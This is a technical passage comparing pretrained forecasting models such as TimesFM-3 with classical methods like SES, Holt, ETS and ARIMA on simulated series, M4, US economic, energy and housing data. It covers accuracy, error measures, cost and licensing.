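Ebrahim and colleagues avoided overlap by generating their own series. They used nine processes, ranging from simple ARIMA models to intermittent demand, and four series lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). They generated 200 series for each of the 36 combinations of process and length, or 7,200 in total. Every method forecast the next 12 values of each series.

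The main model tested was TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model that Google released on August 31, 2026. It was trained on more than a trillion data points, some of them synthetic, so its training data may have included similar processes, though not these series. It was compared with the seasonal naive forecast, Theta, automatic ETS and ARIMA models, and the equal-weight average of the last three. These methods received the true seasonal period, whereas TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

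The table gives the average MASE for series with 48 observations, or four years of monthly data.

| Process | TimesFM-3 | ARIMA | ETS | Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the previous value | 1.381 | 1.415 | 1.570 | 1.478 |
| Depends on the previous value and random shock | 1.518 | 1.575 | 1.834 | 1.688 |
| Drift, with changes that partly persist | 4.274 | 4.679 | 4.547 | 4.313 |
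| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.295 | 1.014 | 1.720 | 1.395 |
| Seasonal ETS | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.741 | 0.731 |
| Wandering level with one sudden jump | 0.825 | 0.925 | 0.869 | 0.924 |
| Growth that levels off | 0.751 | 1.076 | 1.602 | 0.970 |
| Intermittent demand | 0.708 | 0.962 | 0.988 | 0.974 |
| Depends on the previous value, with changing volatility | 1.239 | 1.244 | 1.476 | 1.353 |

The process with a sudden jump otherwise follows Muth's model, for which SES is optimal. Its level changes have a variance of 0.25 and its noise has a variance of 4, so *q* is 0.0625 and the best α without the jump would be 0.22. ETS and TimesFM-3 had errors within about 5 percent of each other at all four lengths, and each had the lower error at two.

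On series whose growth levels off, the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA had a lower error than any of the three alone (Theta's error was 2.262). Theta uses only half of the fitted trend, so its forecasts were probably too low where the others were too high.

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations. A classical method had the lowest in the other 20, and in 10 of those it was ARIMA. Ebrahim and colleagues also compared TimesFM-3 with each alternative separately. TimesFM-3 was more accurate in 27 of the 30 statistically significant comparisons with the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA, but in only 11 of the 20 with ARIMA alone. Differences of less than about 6 percent were usually too small to detect, so the near tie with ARIMA does not show that the two are equally accurate.

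Later, the researchers added Comb, which averages the forecasts from SES, Holt's method and the damped trend method, but they did not include SES or Holt's method as separate competitors. TimesFM-3 won all 29 significant comparisons with Comb.

### Typical and worst results

TimesFM-3's main strength was that it never did very badly. The table divides each method's error by that of the best method for the same process and length. The typical ratio is the geometric mean over the 36 combinations of process and length.

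| Method | Typical ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.12 | 2.18 |
| ARIMA | 1.13 | 2.22 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 1.14 | 2.75 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 1.30 | 3.06 |
| ETS | 1.31 | 3.50 |
| Comb | 1.46 | 4.45 |
| Theta | 1.48 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.35 | 5.70 |

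The four other pretrained models had worst cases similar to those of the classical methods, so pretraining alone does not protect against large errors. When the researchers drew new random parameters for every series and added outliers or extreme shocks, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to about 1.5, while the lowest worst ratio among the main classical methods was between 2.1 and 2.3.

Comb and Theta failed mainly on the seasonal ARIMA process, because both remove a fixed seasonal pattern, but the pattern in that process drifts. More data made this worse. Theta's MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200, because the longer history gave more weight to outdated seasonal patterns.

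### Two seasonal cycles are too few

Automatic ETS and ARIMA made their largest errors, relative to the best method, on monthly seasonal series with only 24 observations. On series generated by an ETS model, ETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The software never chose a seasonal model with only two observations per calendar month.

It chose SES for all 200 of these series. The study therefore accidentally tested SES, but not fairly, because nobody had removed the seasonal pattern first. The seasonal naive forecast avoided this problem because it repeats last year's values and estimates nothing. Most of the Cdiscount forecasters also build on last year's sales without first testing for seasonality.

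Leaving out the two seasonal processes at this length lowers ARIMA's worst ratio from 2.22 to 1.62. The ratio also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In one version of the test, the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves, which they could not do with two cycles. ARIMA's worst ratio was then 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. ARIMA's ratio fell because the seasonal naive forecast had become much worse, not because ARIMA had improved.

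With four or more cycles, ARIMA's errors were 21 to 24 percent lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA process and 4 to 12 percent lower on the seasonal ETS process. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA process at every length. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input usually made its forecasts worse.

The study could not establish why TimesFM-3 fell behind. Its 32-month patches may contribute, because they do not span a whole number of years. Yu and colleagues show that patches can distort a repeating pattern when they do not line up with it. Nobody has tested this explanation on TimesFM-3.

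ARIMA did worse on short series partly because the software had to search for the right model. A version given the correct structure, so that it estimated only the parameters, beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations that used ARIMA processes. In the three non-seasonal combinations with 24 observations, the search raised the error by 10 to 14 percent. Hyndman's simulation showed the same problem, with SES beating ARIMA models chosen by a search.

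### Intermittent demand and the error measure

In the intermittent demand process, a product sells on 30 percent of days, averaging five units on those days. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 26 percent lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but forecasting zero every day gave an even lower MASE at all four lengths. The table gives the range over these lengths.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
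|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3's median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| Mean of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Mean of past sales | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

Forecasting the median, which is zero here, minimises MASE, while forecasting the mean of 1.5 units minimises RMSSE. TimesFM-3's point forecast is the median, so a shop that ordered by it would keep running out of stock. Averaging the model's quantiles gives a more useful forecast, but no better than the mean of past sales, which SES with a small α nearly matches. These simple methods do well here because each day's demand is independent of the past.

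### A decline that never came

TimesFM-3's advantage also shrank at longer horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with forecasts up to 48 steps ahead and separately analysed growth that levels off. On the other eight processes, TimesFM-3 had a lower worst ratio than ARIMA over steps 1 to 12 (1.31 against 2.11) and 13 to 24 (1.39 against 1.60), but a higher one over steps 25 to 48 (1.80 against 1.41).

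The largest errors came from series that had grown and then settled near 200, for which all three pretrained models in this experiment forecast a decline. By step 48, the average forecast was 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM 2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2, while the series stayed near 200. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA, 2.35 for ETS and 1.11 for repeating the last value. SES cannot forecast a decline, because its forecast is always flat. Holt's method can forecast one, but its trend is a single number that a forecaster can inspect and set to zero.

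### Monthly M4 series

Ebrahim and colleagues then randomly sampled 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least ten years of training data and forecast the official 18-month test period. They scored their own forecasts alongside those published by the leading M4 entrants.

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
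| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| ARIMA | 0.891 |
| ETS | 0.900 |
| Comb | 0.911 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 |

TimesFM-3 improved on Comb by 5.4 percent, but the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA achieved nearly nine tenths of that gain without pretraining. FFORMA, which learned from the M4 series how to weight standard forecasting methods, was 3.6 percent better than TimesFM-3. A test based on each method's rank across the series found no significant difference among FFORMA, Smyl's hybrid, the three pretrained models in the table, and the Theta, ETS and ARIMA average, but Comb ranked significantly lower.

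TimesFM-3's documented training data exclude the M4 monthly series, but its developers have not published full details of the synthetic data. Any overlap would favour TimesFM-3, so overlap is unlikely to explain why the average nearly tied with the model.

The length of the history mattered more than the type of model. The researchers repeated the test with only the most recent observations of each series, which gave these MASE values:

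| Months of history | TimesFM-3 | TiRex | Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.046 | 1.027 | 1.096 | 1.175 |
| 48 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 1.019 |
| 96 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.979 |
| All (median 281) | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.939 |

With two years of data, TimesFM-3's error was about 5 percent lower than the average's. With four or more years, their errors were practically equal. This agrees with the simulations, in which the automatic methods needed more than two cycles to estimate a seasonal pattern.

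### Economic data from after the training period

The researchers tested the methods on 101 monthly series on the US economy. Each method received 20 years of data up to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3 could not have memorised the real values for those months, because its documented data on real events end in 2023.

ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540. TiRex and the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA each had 0.556, ETS had 0.572 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607. The only significant difference involving TimesFM-3 was its lead over the seasonal naive forecast, which had 0.896. TimesFM-3's median error was close to ARIMA's (0.426 against 0.411), so a few bad forecasts account for much of the gap in the averages. In those forecasts, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement much too far, as Holt's method often does. One example was the fall in short-term interest rates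 in 2024.

The series all cover the same 18 months of one economy, so their errors are correlated and the effective sample is smaller than the number of series. The results also don't apply directly to retail sales, which are noisier and more seasonal.

### Speed and licence

TimesFM-3 was faster than the automatic ARIMA search and, on a GPU, faster than ETS. On seasonal series with 96 observations, Ebrahim and colleagues measured 25 milliseconds per TimesFM-3 forecast on a consumer GPU. On one CPU core, Theta took 9 milliseconds, ETS 107 and ARIMA 2,370.

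At these speeds, the retailer with 10 million series would need 69 GPU-hours for TimesFM-3 or 296 core-hours for ETS. At $0.05 per core-hour, TimesFM-3 would be cheaper if a GPU-hour cost less than about $0.21. The cost gap is much smaller than the measurements with TimesFM 2.5 suggested, though longer series would take more time.

A retailer cannot use TimesFM-3 as released because its licence forbids commercial use. The licences for TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 allow it. These two models scored nearly the same as TimesFM-3 on the M4 sample, but their worst cases in the simulations were much worse.

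### Energy forecasts with weather data

The models compared with TimesFM-3 in these tests used the same past values and little else. Obermeier and colleagues gave some pretrained models weather forecasts and calendar data as well. Their energy series covered electricity demand, wind and solar power, heating, prices and vehicle charging. Most series had a value every 15 minutes, and the task was to forecast one to three days ahead. The table gives the median root mean squared error, divided by the mean absolute value of the series.

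| Model | Past values only | With weather and calendar data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.573 | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.586 | 0.474 |
| TimesFM | 0.587 | 0.593 |
| XGBoost | | 0.611 |
| Random forest | | 0.696 |

Chronos-2 with outside data had a 23 percent lower error than XGBoost, even though the researchers had trained XGBoost separately for each series. Without outside data, its error was only 6 percent lower. The outside data helped most with wind and solar power, where weather matters most, and lowered Chronos-2's error there from 0.562 to 0.347. For individual households, the error barely changed. TimesFM gained nothing overall from the outside data, so the benefit also depends on how well a model uses it.

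Weather forecasts contain information that past electricity use does not. The month of the year, which did not help TimesFM-3 in the simulations, adds much less when the history already shows the seasonal pattern. Meyer and colleagues found a similar difference with t0. Variables whose future values were known raised its skill score on a public benchmark by 6.3 points, versus 2.7 for variables known only up to the present.

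Overlap with the training data probably does not explain the result. Obermeier and colleagues found none of their datasets in the models' published training sources. On the datasets least likely to have leaked, TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 still had median errors of 0.36 and 0.38, compared with 0.46 for XGBoost.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged the tree models, because the researchers tuned their settings on at most 5,000 observations, or about 52 days of quarter-hourly data, before training on the full history. More importantly for simple methods, the benchmark included no exponential smoothing, ARIMA or naive forecasts. It shows that pretrained models can replace separately trained tree models on energy data, but not how much they improve on a seasonal smoothing method.

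### FACTS-MAS: Holt's method as an agent

*FACTS-MAS* (Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan, 2026) tests Holt's method directly against a pretrained model. FACTS-MAS is a "multi-agent" system in which each agent forecasts from one kind of evidence. The researchers used it to forecast the number of homes for sale in 15 US metropolitan areas 4, 8 and 13 weeks ahead.

Most of the agents are ordinary statistical models. One forecasts from past inventory, using Holt's method for 4 weeks ahead and a damped trend on seasonally adjusted data for 8 and 13 weeks. Others use the seasonal pattern, interest rates and other economic data, and the characteristics of each city. Only the agent for natural disasters uses a language model.

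The system measures each agent's skill as one minus the ratio of its percentage error to that of the naive forecast. It takes each agent's median skill over the last 104 weeks and uses these medians in place of negative losses to compute exponential weights, with a learning rate of 20. If there are two agents with median skills of 0.50 and 0.40, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

The disaster and city agents contributed nothing. The forecasts became worse the more the system adjusted them for disasters, so the best adjustment was zero. The economic agent was no more accurate than the naive forecast. The table gives average percentage errors from 2021 to 2025.

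| Method | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4.19% | 7.23% | 10.81% |
| Naive after seasonal adjustment | 2.89% | 4.77% | 6.95% |
| Holt | 2.37% | 5.43% | 10.23% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 2.36% | 4.86% | 8.27% |
| Damped trend after seasonal adjustment | 1.97% | 3.61% | 5.66% |
| FACTS-MAS | 2.12% | 3.62% | 5.73% |

Holt's method matched TimesFM 2.5 at a four-week horizon, but its errors were 12 percent larger at eight weeks and 24 percent larger at thirteen. Damping the trend and removing the seasonal pattern made its errors 16 to 32 percent lower than TimesFM's. But TimesFM received only the last 52 weeks of data, so it had no earlier years to show whether a seasonal movement had occurred before. The damped method used seasonal factors from several years.

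The data also favoured methods that extend a trend, because Zillow, the property website that publishes the figures, reports a four-week average. Even if the underlying number of homes followed a random walk, neighbouring weekly changes in this average would have a correlation of 0.75, because each averages four underlying weekly changes and shares three of them with the next. On the unsmoothed figures, Holt's method was slightly worse than the naive forecast at 8 weeks and clearly worse at 13 weeks (13.0 percent against 11.4 percent).

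The researchers then froze the system and tested it on new forecasts from February to September 2026. At eight weeks, the errors were 1.93 percent for FACTS-MAS, 1.94 percent for the damped trend and 2.60 percent for TimesFM. A language model that used reasoning to produce a forecast had an error of 2.23 percent, which did not differ statistically significantly from the error of either FACTS-MAS or the damped trend. On the unsmoothed figures, the damped trend had no clear advantage over the naive forecast with seasonal adjustment (2.71 against 2.68 percent), though both beat TimesFM (3.69 percent).

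Combining the agents therefore did not improve on the best one. At eight weeks, the damped trend received 97 percent of the weight, so the ensemble nearly amounted to a single method.

Karthikeyan and colleagues also applied the system to weekly unemployment claims in 15 states, excluding the pandemic period. Holt's method after seasonal adjustment had the lowest error at every horizon (17.7, 19.2 and 20.6 percent, against 17.9, 19.2 and 20.6 percent for FACTS-MAS). The differences are tiny, and the researchers added this version of Holt's method after seeing the other results.

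### Mixing simple and pretrained forecasters

FACTS-MAS could include a pretrained model as one of its agents, but the housing study used TimesFM only for comparison. Karthikeyan and colleagues cite Modi and Pan (2025), who built ensembles around a pretrained model for an electricity-load series. Averaging over resampled data, combining forecasts by regression and correcting the remaining errors reduced both the variance and the bias of the model's forecasts. Soni and colleagues' rule, which chooses between a pretrained and a linear model for each series, also beat either model alone.

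On the 1,000 M4 series, TimesFM-3 and the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA both had a MASE of 0.929. An equal-weight mixture of the two would have scored 0.929 or less, because averaging forecasts cannot raise MASE above the members' mean score. Under squared error, the improvement over the members' mean error depends only on how much the two forecasts disagree, which a forecaster can calculate before the outcomes are known.

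Mixing is riskier when one member fails badly. On the series that settled near 200, an equal mixture of TimesFM-3 and a flat forecast would still show half of the decline that TimesFM-3 wrongly predicted. On seasonal series with only two years of data, the classical average would be the member that makes the mixture worse.

Adaptive weights could reduce the influence of a failing member, but only after it had made errors. A pretrained model could be added to such an ensemble like any other forecaster. Adding one to the 73 Cdiscount forecasters would raise the theoretical upper bound on the regret of exponential weights by less than 0.2 percent. It would also add variety, which helped the French electricity ensembles, because a pretrained model differs from SES and Holt's method far more than another version of either with a different α would.
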